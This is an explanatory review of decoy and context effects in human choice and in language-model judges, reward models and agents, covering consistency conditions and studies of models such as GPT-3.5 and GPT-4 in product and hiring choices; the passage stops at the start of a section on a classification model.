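# Context effects in AI preference judgments: errors or legitimate sensitivity to alternatives

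## AI judges, reward models and the effects of added options

A context effect is a change in the preference between two options caused by the other options available. Researchers in psychology and marketing have documented such effects in human choice since the 1970s. Whether language models show them too is now a practical question, because developers and companies use these models to compare answers, job candidates and products.

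Suppose a language model compares two answers to a question about how vaccines work. Answer X is accurate but long, and answer Y is short but gets some details wrong. On scales from 0 to 10 for accuracy and brevity, X scores (8, 4) and Y scores (4, 8). In 100 runs, the model picks each answer 50 times. Someone then adds a third answer, D, which scores (7, 3). D is slightly less accurate and slightly longer than X, so there is no reason to prefer it to X on these two criteria, and the model never picks it. But in 100 runs with D included, the model picks X 60 times and Y 40 times, even though the text of X and Y hasn't changed.

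When adding option D shifts a model's preference between answers X and Y, D may be irrelevant to that comparison, which would make the shift a mistake. Or D may carry information that a sensible judge would use, such as how much accuracy an answer of a given length usually offers. The distinction matters because a developer who takes the shift for an error will want to remove it from the training data.

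A judge's choice set, or menu, is the set of options it faces on one occasion. Its verdicts can change when an option is added to the menu, but also when someone rewords the prompt or reorders the answers. An experimenter has to control for these other effects, for example by rotating the positions of the answers, before attributing a shift to the added option.

### What the models do

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score, compare or rank outputs. Developers use these judges to compare versions of a system when human graders would be too slow or expensive.

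A reward model also rates outputs, but developers train it for the purpose. They start from preference data, which record which of two answers a person (or another model) preferred, and adjust the reward model until the difference between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer the first. They then use the scores to steer another model. For example, they can generate sixteen answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, or use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the other model becomes more likely to give answers that score well. A quirk in an LLM judge distorts an evaluation, but the same quirk in a reward model can affect the behaviour of the system that the reward model helps to train.

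Whether an added option can change anything depends on how many options the model is given at once. In pointwise judging, the model scores one answer at a time. Apart from random variation between runs, X gets the same score whether or not D exists, so D cannot affect the comparison at this stage. Most reward models work this way once trained. In listwise judging, the prompt contains three or more answers, so D can influence how the model reads X and Y. Listwise judging is attractive because it needs fewer model calls. Ranking ten answers takes one call, while comparing every pair takes forty-five.

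A pairwise judge sees only two answers at a time, so adding D can't change its verdict on X against Y, but it can change a ranking built from many such verdicts. For example, a judge might compare answers on accuracy and brevity, and call a tie when each answer wins on one. X and Y tie under this rule. When D is added, X beats it on both criteria, while Y and D tie because D is more accurate and Y is shorter. X now has one win and Y has none, so X ranks above Y even though the two still tie when compared directly. If the judge instead added up the two scores, X and Y would have 12 each and D would have 10, so X and Y would both beat D and remain level.

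### Three answers to add

Researchers who study human choice call the added option the "decoy", the option it is expected to help the "target", and the target's rival the "competitor". They distinguish three effects by the decoy's position relative to the other two options.

Adding D should produce the attraction effect, if it has any effect. D is worse than X on both criteria but more accurate than Y, so X dominates D but Y does not. X is therefore the target, the option whose share should rise.

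For the compromise effect, the added answer, Z, is flawless but enormously long, with scores of (10, 1). No other answer dominates Z. X was previously the longer and more accurate of the two answers, but it now lies between Z and Y on both criteria, and this middle position is predicted to make it more likely to be chosen.

The similarity effect requires adding X′, a slight rewording of X. People who want accuracy then split between X and X′, while people who want brevity still have only Y. X′ takes its share mainly from X, so this time Y is the target.

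X′ and D both resemble X, but X′, which is as good as X, should hurt it, while D, which is slightly worse on both counts, should help it. Predicting the effect of an added answer therefore requires knowing quite precisely how good that answer is.

### The human evidence

Amos Tversky described the similarity effect in 1972 and proposed elimination by aspects as a mechanism. The chooser picks a feature, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option remains. Someone who picks accuracy discards Y and has little basis for choosing between X and X′, while someone who picks brevity discards X and X′ and chooses Y. If each feature is picked half the time, adding X′ changes the shares from 0.50 for X and 0.50 for Y to 0.25 for X, 0.25 for X′ and 0.50 for Y.

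The attraction effect surprised people more, because it runs against the similarity effect. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, rolls of film and television sets, each described by two numbers. The share choosing Car A over Car B rose from 44% to 66% when the researchers added a decoy that was worse than Car A on Car A's weaker attribute. Across the six product classes, the share choosing the target, the option the decoy was meant to favour, rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, by about 9 points on average, while only 2% of choices went to the decoys themselves. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share fell only from 56% to 53%, which the researchers attributed to students repeating their earlier answers.

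The decoy's effect depended on which attributes it fell short on. Decoys that fell short only on the target's weak attribute added 13 points, those that fell short only on its strong attribute added 4, and those that fell short on both, like D in the example, added 8.

Huber and colleagues list several possible reasons why adding a useless option helps a similar one. One is that the added option widens the range of scores, which makes the similar option's weakness look smaller. Among the vaccine answers, brevity scores run from 4 to 8 before D is added, so X's deficit of 4 points covers the whole range. With D they run from 3 to 8, and the same deficit covers four fifths of the range. If this were the only reason, a decoy that stretched the range further should help more, but in the experiment it did not. Another possible reason is that a student who assumes every listed product has buyers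 may infer that products like the target are popular. The researchers call that inference misplaced, which it was in their experiment because they had invented the decoys, but it would not be misplaced everywhere.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, preferred an explanation based on justification. A person who cannot decide whether accuracy matters more than brevity can still point out that X beats D on both, a reason that holds however the two criteria are weighted. The same reasoning predicted the compromise effect, then untested, in which people unsure of the weights favor the middle option because it is easy to defend. In an experiment with 372 students, an option's share of choices averaged 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and nine of the eleven differences were statistically significant.

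In one comparison, students chose between an apartment 11 miles away in very good condition and one 6 miles away in fair condition, and half chose the nearer one. Another group saw the same two plus a shabbier apartment 1 mile away, which was described but unavailable. In that group, 66% chose the apartment at 6 miles. Nobody could choose the third apartment, so the increase came from its presence in the list. When the extreme option is available, the effect is harder to isolate because that option also draws some people away from the one closest to it. Simonson therefore predicted only that the middle option would gain relative to the other existing one.

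Half of the students in that study expected to defend their choices in front of the class. This strengthened the attraction effect by 17 points on average, consistent with the idea that people choose what they can justify. That idea also predicted a stronger compromise effect, but the compromise effect barely changed.

### Failures and reversals

In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) pointed out that nearly all demonstrations of the attraction effect, which for three decades had seemed one of the safer findings in consumer research, used products described by a small grid of numbers. They ran 19 studies in which people tasted the drink, saw the view from the apartment or read the name of the film, and found no attraction effect in any of them. Decoys lowered the target's share about as often as they raised it. In the only change that passed their significance test,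 the target lost share. Volvic spring water fell from 70% to 52% when a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water was added to the list.

The same researchers could make the effect appear or disappear by changing only how they displayed the probabilities. People chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, with or without a decoy that offered a 23% chance of $507. When the probabilities were written as numbers, the decoy doubled the share of people choosing the $516 gamble, from 14% to 28%. When they were drawn as shaded areas on a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, made 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 product classes and got 11 reliable results, fewer than expected from the studies' statistical power. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions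 also reduced the effect in those studies.

The attraction effect does not seem to require numerical attributes, though. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, showed people photographs of olive oil bottles in two sizes, the larger one more expensive. Adding a decoy, a large bottle that was only partly full, raised the share choosing the full large bottle from 42.5% to 69.9%. These shares exclude people who picked a decoy, but only 24 of nearly 1,500 participants did, too few to account for a rise of 27 points. The effect appeared whenever people could see an attribute as more or less of something, such as volume or distance. It reversed when the options differed in qualities like colour or shape.

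Layout also matters, enough that it should worry anyone who writes prompts for an AI judge. *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, a 2021 review by Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, describes experiments that changed only whether a table listed the options in rows or columns. With options in rows, people showed attraction and compromise effects and a reversed similarity effect. With options in columns, they showed the similarity effect, little or no attraction effect, and a reversed compromise effect. The attraction and compromise effects also grow when people have longer to decide, whereas the similarity effect appears even under a deadline of a quarter of a second. *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*, by Trueblood, Liu and colleagues, reports that very few participants show all three effects in one experiment, even though most people show each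 one when a separate experiment tests it alone.

Researchers disagree about why some studies failed to find the attraction effect. Its discoverers replied in 2014 that those studies had broken its known preconditions: participants must not already have a strong favourite, must be able to see that the target dominates the decoy, and must not find the decoy repellent or oddly appealing. A later team met all of these conditions with real films and still found no effect. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, in *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making*, add a precondition that they think everyone had missed, that the competitor must not clearly beat the decoy. Like the model of the pairwise judge, theirs tallies pairwise wins, so beating the decoy gives the target an advantage only if the competitor doesn't beat it too. In their experiments, star shapes that met this condition produced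 an attraction effect in a triangular layout, and rectangles that only weakly met it produced none.

Trueblood and colleagues attribute this to attention. In their simulations, a chooser who spends more time comparing similar options shows all three standard effects, while one who spends more time comparing dissimilar options shows reversed attraction and compromise effects. Layout can shift attention either way. The two accounts are compatible, and for a judge that reads X, Y and D, both raise the practical question of whether it goes through the criteria one at a time or forms an overall impression of each answer. If it forms an overall impression that weights accuracy and brevity equally, Y beats D by 12 to 10, and D should not help X.

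There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Devine, Goulding and colleagues analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (2025). In pairs of popular wines where one was cheaper and the other better rated, preference shifted by roughly 1% toward the wine that dominated the average of the other bottles on offer. The shift was far weaker among people who bought wine often.

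The effect is small, and the method makes it hard to interpret. The researchers had no record of what was on the shelves, so they inferred each choice set from what other customers bought in the same shop on the same day. This excludes any bottle that nobody bought, even though an option that nobody chooses is the purest kind of decoy. The analysis controls for the size of the choice set, its prices and ratings, and weekends, but not for the shop itself, so some of the shift could reflect differences between the shops' customers. Devine and colleagues also cite a large field experiment on a flight-booking site that found no attraction effect among recommended flights.

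The human studies therefore don't yield a single prediction for AI judges, and the models themselves have to be tested. A shopping agent that reads a table of prices and star ratings faces the same kind of choice as the students who chose Car A. A judge that compares two essays reads prose rather than numerical scores, and in people the effect tends to vanish with that kind of material.

### Conditions for consistent choice

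To call any of these shifts inconsistent one needs a standard of consistency, and the literature has several, which people often run together.

Transitivity is the most familiar consistency condition. It requires that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that people violate this condition in predictable ways in some circumstances. Transitivity concerns only pairwise preferences, so a judge can satisfy or violate it without ever seeing three options together.

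Contraction consistency, which the economist Amartya Sen called condition alpha, requires that an option chosen from a set also be chosen from any subset that contains it. A judge that always names exactly one winner must violate this condition if its pairwise verdicts form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then whichever option the judge picks from all three loses to one of the others when the two are compared alone.

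A judge can have transitive pairwise preferences and still violate contraction consistency. For example, it might pick Y over X and prefer both to D in pairwise comparisons, but pick X when shown all three. A developer who checks pairwise data for cycles will therefore not detect an attraction effect.

Real choosers are noisy, and for them the conditions have to speak about probabilities. Regularity requires that adding an option never raise the probability of choosing an existing one. In symbols, if x belongs to a set A and A is part of a larger set B, then

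P(x; A) ≥ P(x; B).

When every probability is 0 or 1, regularity is the same as contraction consistency. It is a weak requirement that most models of choice satisfy, including Tversky's elimination by aspects. In 1977 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce wrote that it was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted. Experiments showing the attraction effect refuted it five years later. Violating regularity can still be reasonable. Huber and colleagues repeat an older example of a diner who never orders the most expensive dish on the menu. If the restaurant adds an even more expensive dish, the diner may order the one that used to be the most expensive.

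Luce's own condition asks for more. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, requires the ratio of two options' probabilities to be the same in every choice set that contains both:

P(x; A) / P(y; A) = P(x; B) / P(y; B).

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a new option takes share from the existing options in proportion to the shares they had. If X and Y each have a 0.50 share and a new option D takes 0.20, X and Y must each lose 0.10. The table compares this case with some others.

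| Choice set | X | Y | Added option | Ratio of X to Y | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.50 | 0.50 | none | 1.0 | | |
| X, Y and D | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.0 | holds | holds |
| X, Y and D | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 1.5 | broken | holds |
| X, Y and D | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.7 | broken | broken |
| X, Y and X′ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | broken | holds |

With shares of 0.48 for X and 0.32 for Y, adding D has lowered Y's share far more than X's. The ratio has changed, which violates IIA, but neither share has risen, so regularity holds. At 0.60, X's share has risen, which violates regularity. Any violation of regularity also violates IIA, as Rath and colleagues note. Shares sum to one, so if adding D raises X's share, Y's must fall, and the ratio changes. The last row, with the near-copy of X, shows why almost nobody defends IIA as a description of human choice.

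IIA and regularity either both hold or both fail unless someone picks the added option. If D gets no votes, X and Y still share the whole total, so any change in their split raises the share of one of them and violates both conditions. This happens in the vaccine example, where the model never chose D but moved from 50–50 to 60–40.

Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives is often confused with Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name, which comes from voting theory. Arrow's condition applies to combining several people's rankings into one group ranking. It requires that the group's ranking of X against Y depend only on how the individuals rank X against Y. Arrow's condition keeps the options the same and changes the voters' rankings, whereas Luce's keeps the chooser the same and changes the options.

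Suppose five graders rank X, Y and D, and an option earns two points for each first place and one for each second place. Three graders rank them X, Y, D and two rank them Y, X, D, so X beats Y by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer Y then move D above X, Y wins by 7 points to 6, even though no grader has changed their preference between X and Y. The scoring rule therefore violates Arrow's condition. The example contains no context effect in the sense at issue, because no option was added or removed. Arrow's condition is relevant when a developer pools the rankings of many annotators or judges, but it does not apply to D's effect on a single judge's verdict.

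### Populations with fixed rankings

An option's share usually combines choices from many people or many runs of a model, so it can shift even if no individual responded to the choice set.

A group's choices can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose 1,000 people each have a fixed ranking of all possible answers, and 500 prefer X for its accuracy while 500 prefer Y for its brevity. If X′, a near-copy of X, is added, the people who want accuracy might split over the wording, with 250 choosing each version, while the other 500 still choose Y. The ratio of X choices to Y choices then falls from 1 to 0.5, which violates IIA.

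The shares of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20 can arise in the same way if 180 people rank D first and Y second, and 20 rank D first and X second. Preferring D to X would be odd, since X beats D on accuracy and brevity, but perhaps these people like D's tone. The compromise effect requires even odder preferences. For Z to take more share from Y than from X, some people must rank Z first, Y second and X third, which means they prefer both extremes to the middle option. This is mathematically possible but too implausible to be a good explanation.

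No such population can break regularity. Anyone who picks X when D is available ranks X above every other option, so they would also pick X if D were removed. Adding D therefore cannot increase the number of people who choose X, however strange their rankings are and however many kinds of people the population contains. This requires only that the same mix of people face both choice sets, which random assignment ensures but the comparison of wine shops does not.

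A violation of regularity is therefore the stronger evidence that verdicts depend on the choice set. The same argument applies to a single model sampled many times. A judge might in effect draw a new ranking on each run, weighing accuracy heavily on some runs and brevity on others. If the draw does not depend on the choice set, adding D cannot raise X's share. When X's share does rise, as in the vaccine example, random variation in the model's weighting between runs is not enough to explain the increase.

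Many experiments do not report the data this test needs. A common measure is the target's share divided by the combined share of target and competitor. With shares of 0.48 and 0.32, this measure is 0.60, up from 0.50. That looks like a sizeable attraction effect, but it could also occur if everyone had a fixed ranking. Castillo similarly objects that the name "attraction effect" covers two findings, only one of which violates regularity.

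Some studies also omit the two-option set and compare a menu whose decoy favours X with one whose decoy favours Y. These studies can still show that regularity fails. Under regularity, X's share in the first menu can't exceed its share against Y alone, and Y's share in the second can't exceed its share against X alone. Those two baseline shares sum to 100%, so regularity has failed if X's share in the first menu and Y's share in the second total more than 100%. In Simonson's experiment, the cheaper of two beers took 43% when the added beer was worse than it, and the more expensive one took 77% when the added beer was worse than that one, for a total of 120%.

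## Attraction and compromise effects when language models choose between described options

The original attraction experiment needs little adaptation for a language model. It described each car and beer with two numbers, so a researcher can type similar options into a prompt, ask for a choice, and ask again with a decoy added. Two teams did this with the models available in 2023 and early 2024, and both reported attraction effects. A 2025 study that used newly invented products found an attraction effect in people but not in the models imitating them.

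### Before and after instruction tuning

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it on examples of instructions with good responses (instruction tuning), and many train it further against a reward model (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested whether these later steps make models more prone to three human biases, including the attraction effect.

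Their prompts offered frying pans, phones, cars or houses, each with a price and a quality rating. In one example, Brand 1 costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, while Brand 2 costs $350 and has a rating of 60. The decoy, Brand 3, costs $438 and also has a rating of 60. Brand 2 dominates the decoy because it offers the same quality for less money, but Brand 1 does not because its quality is lower. The researchers took realistic prices from the websites of American shops, wrote four versions of the question and used every order of the options. This gave 432 prompts without a decoy and 5,184 with one.

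Each model's score is the target's share with the decoy minus its share without the decoy. A score of 0.20 means the target gained 20 percentage points. Because the score uses the target's share of all choices, a score reliably above zero violates regularity.

| Model | Training | Score when the target is the more expensive option | Score when the target is the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | base | −0.15 | −0.17 |
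| DaVinci-002 | instruction-tuned | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 | instruction-tuned, then RLHF | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | base | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | instruction-tuned | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | base | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | instruction-tuned | 0.24 | −0.03 |

Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning introduces or amplifies the biases. Their results for the attraction effect only partly support this. The score rose between the base model and the last tuned version in its family in five of six comparisons, but one of those increases (Mistral with a cheaper target) was not statistically significant. Only three of the six tuned scores were above zero. The pattern was much more consistent for another of the three biases, an excessive preference for certain gains over risky ones, where base models scored between 0.00 and 0.09 and tuned models between 0.17 and 0.67.

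Some of the rise in the attraction scores was probably not caused by decoys. DaVinci, the base GPT-3 model, almost always picked the last option. Averaged over all orders, a model that always does this picks the target half the time when there are two options and a third of the time when there are three, which gives a score of −0.17. DaVinci's scores were −0.15 and −0.17. The tuned versions may score closer to zero only because they had begun to respond to prices and ratings. A model that picks at random would also score −0.17, so zero is not a neutral baseline for a model whose choices are partly positional or random. For such a model, a positive score understates the decoy's effect.

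The lowest score in the table, Flan-T5's −0.18, has a different cause. Without a decoy, this model almost always chose the more expensive product, so the target's share had no room to grow. When an even more expensive decoy was added, the model sometimes chose the decoy instead. Choosing a more expensive product that is no better is a mistake on any view of rationality, but it isn't an attraction effect.

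The clearest evidence that tuning matters is Mistral's score with the more expensive target, which rose from 0.03 before tuning to 0.24 after. But this figure is an average over products, and only some of the product-level results were significant.

The researchers tested GPT-4, then among the most capable models, separately because OpenAI had not released its base version. It sometimes declined to choose, so they began the prompt with an unrelated example question, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. GPT-4 scored 0.38 when the target was the more expensive option and a non-significant 0.05 when it was the cheaper one. DaVinci-003 scored 0.00 and 0.03, respectively. A developer who tested only cheaper targets would have concluded that GPT-4 showed almost no effect.

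### The recruiter experiment

The phone prompts don't specify how much quality is worth, so no answer to them is correct. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tried to specify the trade-off. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a fair and experienced recruiter and hire a nurse. The job required clinical decision-making and patient care, and they told the models that the two were "EQUALLY" important.

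Candidate A had 3 years of clinical decision-making and 6 years of patient care. Candidate B had 6 years of clinical decision-making and 3 of patient care. In the treatment condition, the prompt added candidate C, who had 2 and 5 years, one less than A in each. A is therefore the target, B the competitor and C the decoy. A and B each have 9 years in total, and C has 7.

The researchers repeated this for five other jobs: software developer, welder, house cleaner, mechanical engineer and social psychologist. For the last two, one of the qualifications was an academic degree instead of years of experience. They ran every prompt in all six orders of the candidates and combined the results to control for position and option letter. For GPT-3.5, they could read the probability of each answer directly. For GPT-4, they sampled 100 answers per order, 600 in total.

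The decoy raised the target's probability for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five of six with GPT-4. The increases were larger on average with GPT-4, but its choice of a mechanical engineer showed no significant shift. Like the phone study, this one measured the target's share of all choices, so the increases violate regularity.

The null result for the engineer depended on the decoy's qualifications. Valkanova and Yordanov then gave the decoy every possible combination of qualifications while keeping the other two candidates fixed. When the decoy engineer had the same degree as the target, GPT-4's preference for the target rose significantly. Across jobs, a decoy that only one of the other candidates dominated helped that candidate. Decoys worse than both had little influence, as in people.

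Some of the added candidates were better than the target but lacked a work permit, so the recruiter could not hire them. Like the unavailable apartment in Simonson's experiment, they tended to help the similar candidate, though less consistently.

The same map showed a compromise effect, which was strong in GPT-4 and weaker in GPT-3.5. Adding a candidate with scores of (1, 8), who is better than A at patient care and worse at clinical decision-making, puts A in the middle. GPT-4 chose A more often from these three candidates than from A and B alone. This is a demanding version of the compromise effect because A's share of all choices rose even though GPT-4 could also choose the extreme candidate.

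Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, extended the list to four effects, testing several GPT models for similarity, attraction, compromise and repulsion. In repulsion, the reverse of attraction, an inferior decoy lowers the share of the option it resembles. The models showed all four effects in the same direction as people do, though not at the same size, and the decoy's position affected their choices somewhat differently. The models were also sensitive to context when they wrote suggestions or lists of pros and cons, which is closer to how people use them. Both attraction and repulsion can appear because they can occur at different decoy positions. Knowing that models show context effects is therefore little help in predicting the effect of a particular decoy unless its position is also known.

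### Pronouns and warnings

Two further results from the recruiter study bear on whether the shifts are reasonable, and the first concerns gender. The researchers gave the target and competitor opposite genders by writing "his" or "her" in the descriptions, then varied the decoy's pronoun. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target significantly more when the two shared a gender. In two of the six jobs, a male decoy lowered the chances of a female target who was better than him on both qualifications. GPT-4 showed no significant difference on average, although the pronoun seemed to matter in three jobs.

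GPT-3.5's basic attraction effect could be defended on the grounds that a third candidate provides information about what experience is worth. That defence can't explain the pronoun result, because changing "his" to "her" provides no information about the value of a year of patient care. Valkanova and Yordanov suggest a better explanation, that a shared pronoun makes two descriptions look more alike and so easier to compare. They note that human recruiters have shown a similar pattern.

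Second, warning the models about the attraction effect did not reliably reduce it. The warning explained the effect, gave an example of a biased hiring decision and recommended ways to avoid one, but the average effect did not change significantly in either model. It also did not change significantly across four descriptions of the recruiter's role, which differed in length, flattery and instructions to be unbiased.

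This test averaged over only six jobs, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. GPT-4's results also varied by job. The warning reduced or reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists but slightly increased it for the others. A reversal is not an improvement if the target is now chosen less often because a similar but weaker option is present. A developer who relied on such a warning would need to check its effect for each job.

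### New products and imitated people

In one of the 19 studies in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested the attraction and compromise effects on 501 people and their digital twins. Each twin was a language model prompted with one person's answers to a survey of more than 500 questions and asked to respond as that person would. Each person made three choices among printers, televisions or telephone plans described by price and quality: one between two options, one with an attraction decoy and one with an extreme option. The twins then faced the same choices. The researchers invented all the products for the study, so no model could have seen them in training.

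| Effect on the log-odds of choosing the target | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 0.18 (p = 0.01) | −0.24 (p = 0.10) |
| Compromise | 0.06 (p = 0.38) | −0.54 (p < 0.001) |

The analysis coded choices without a decoy as −1 and choices with one as 1, so adding a decoy changes the log-odds by twice the coefficient. For people, the attraction decoy raised the odds of choosing the target by about 43%. The twins showed no significant attraction effect, and their coefficient had the opposite sign. People showed no compromise effect overall, but those who took longest to answer did. For the twins, adding the extreme option cut the odds of choosing the target by about two thirds.

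That last figure does not necessarily show a reversed compromise effect. Some twins may have liked the extreme option best, and the analysis did not measure whether the target became less popular relative to the competitor.

The missing attraction effect is harder to dismiss, but it also has several possible explanations. The twins chose the target far more often than people did in every condition, with odds about 17 times as high. As with Flan-T5, a strong existing preference for the target leaves little room for a decoy to increase it. Unlike GPT-4 in the recruiter study, the twins were predicting a named person's choice instead of making their own. Their predictions were only moderately accurate, matching the person's choice on 59% of attraction trials, where guessing would give 33%. Peng and colleagues also found across their project that twins tend to be more rational than the people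 they imitate, which could remove an attraction effect.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The models in the phone and recruiter studies are now several generations old. No one appears to have published a comparison of how the leading models of 2026 choose with and without a decoy when the options are described by two attributes. Existing studies come close to this design but differ from it in some important respect.

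The nearest evidence comes from agents that shop by operating a website. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, report that Bösch found a decoy effect in such agents in 2025. Their own experiment ran 3,600 agents on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it tested preselected defaults and social cues, not decoys. Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, roughly halved the odds that an agent would accept a default but raised the odds that it would follow a social cue by about 70%.

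More reasoning may therefore not remove an attraction effect, and could even strengthen it if Simonson was right that people pick the target because it is easy to justify. A model that writes out its reasons before choosing will readily list A's advantage over C on both qualifications. Attraction effects in humans also grow when people have more time to decide. An experimenter could easily test this by running the nurse prompt at several reasoning settings.

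*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) describes a simulation in which a language model guides travellers' choice of road. In two of the three settings, an inferior third road attracted only 1% or 2% of travellers, but adding it shifted traffic towards the road that dominated it, compared with the predictions of a standard traffic model fitted to the two-road results. This resembles an attraction effect, but the simulated travellers also respond to congestion, so each road's share depends partly on what other travellers choose.

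Other recent studies use suitable models but not the manipulation needed to test for these effects. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) offered models sets of three products but did not compare them with sets that lacked a decoy. Its results suggest that such a test would be hard to design, because having the highest rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 91 percentage points for GPT-5 and 98 for OpenAI's o3. An experimenter would first have to find prices and ratings that leave these models close to undecided. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports "context effects" in 12 models, including GPT-5.4, but it uses the term for wording that presents a purchase as pleasurable or practical. The one pre-registered test from 2026 that adds options and measures the change, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), concerns classification.

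### Recitation or habit

Language models have been trained on descriptions of the attraction effect in textbooks, marketing blogs and thousands of papers. Most use the same kind of example, so a model that picks the target may be reproducing a familiar answer. If models show the effect only when a prompt looks like the textbook experiment, it should disappear when an AI judge compares essays. It may persist if they have acquired a general habit of favouring any option that beats a similar one.

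The digital twins' lack of an attraction effect fits the first explanation, since the products they chose between were new. Another study in the same project also fits, although it tested defaults, which change only the preselected option. Peng and colleagues used the exact wording of a famous organ donation experiment, in which people are more likely to be donors if they have to opt out. The twins showed a large effect, while the people they were imitating showed none. On a green-energy question with altered company names, the people showed a large effect and the twins showed no significant one. The researchers suggest that the organ donation experiment is better represented in the training data.

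Two pairs of results are weak support for such a general explanation, and the recruiter study counts against its simplest version. No textbook covers every possible decoy for a choice between welders. The favoured candidate changed when the decoy moved, so a model that recognised the experiment and recited "the option next to the decoy wins" would still have to work out which candidate dominates the third one. Doing so is already most of what it takes to have the habit of favouring the dominating option. The failed warning is less informative because it told the models which experiment they were in, and a model that recognises the experiment could either correct for the effect or act it out.

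The base models were also trained on vast amounts of text, quite possibly including accounts of the attraction effect, yet they mostly scored near or below zero, so exposure alone is evidently not enough. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that the examples used in instruction tuning and human feedback may contain similar questions and answers. The base models may instead have learned the pattern but followed the task too poorly to show it. No experiment has separated these explanations. One could tune the same base model twice, once on the full tuning data and once with all product comparisons removed.

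### What "equally important" settles

The nurse prompt seems to make any shift an error. If the two qualifications count equally, then (3, 6) and (6, 3) are tied under any rule that treats the qualifications alike, even one that gives less credit for each extra year or rewards balance. The tie holds whether or not C applies, so a recruiter following the instruction has no reason to favour A because of C.

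But a tie also means that neither choice is wrong. The prompt requires exactly one hire, so the model has to break the tie somehow, and choosing A because A beats the third candidate on both counts does not make the employer worse off. It does harm B, whose chances drop because the third candidate applied, and an applicant could exploit the process by submitting a second, weaker CV. An employer who cares about equal treatment therefore has reason to object, even though the quality of the hire is the same.

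Testing whether the decoy can produce a worse hire requires a different experiment. Suppose B had (6, 4), for a total of 10 against A's 9. If adding C still moved choices towards A, the model would be passing over the better candidate under its instructions. Valkanova and Yordanov did not test this, because they kept A and B fixed while they moved the decoy. In a few of their jobs, the model did not split its choices evenly even without a decoy, which suggests that it was not applying equal weights.

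One explanation of the human effect is that the decoy widens the range of scores. This suggests a reading of "equally important" under which the shift follows the instruction. A recruiter might rescale each qualification so that the weakest applicant gets 0 and the strongest gets 1, and add the two scores. With only A and B, each candidate totals 1. When C joins with (2, 5), clinical experience runs from 2 to 6 years and patient care still runs from 3 to 6. A now scores 0.25 for clinical experience and 1 for patient care, a total of 1.25, while B scores 1 and 0, a total of 1. The recruiter now prefers A, having given the two qualifications equal weight throughout.

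Rescaling qualifications by their range among the applicants is hard to defend in the nurse example, because both are already measured in years. It makes a year of patient care worth more than a year of clinical work simply because of who applied. Rescaling is easier to defend for the mechanical engineer. The prompt gives a degree and years of design experience equal weight, but doesn't specify how many years a master's degree is worth. A recruiter has to put the two on a common scale, and using the range among the applicants is a crude but understandable way to do it. An equal-weight instruction therefore makes the case for error much stronger when the attributes share a unit.

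Rescaling also makes testable predictions. A decoy with (2, 2) stretches both ranges equally and leaves A and B tied, which fits the finding that candidates worse than both had little influence. But the extreme candidate with (1, 8) also leaves A and B tied, at 1 each, so rescaling cannot explain why GPT-4 then preferred A. It also cannot explain why GPT-3.5 responded to a pronoun.

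## What an added option does to a model that judges or classifies

When a model chooses between two phones described by price and quality rating, the prompt already contains the scores. A model comparing essays has to work out how good each one is, and the other essays in the prompt could affect that assessment as well as the final choice. Few studies test this directly. The most carefully controlled one uses classification, where one label is correct. In others, models rank exam answers or rate the credibility of web pages. Two studies come closer to a direct test because they change the third answer in a set of rival answers to the same question.

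### One more label on the list

Jev is a commercial decision model. A company sends it a message and a list of labels, and it returns a probability for each label but writes no text. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, published in October 2026, tests whether those probabilities depend on the rest of the list. The researchers fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis code before making 299,463 calls to the model.

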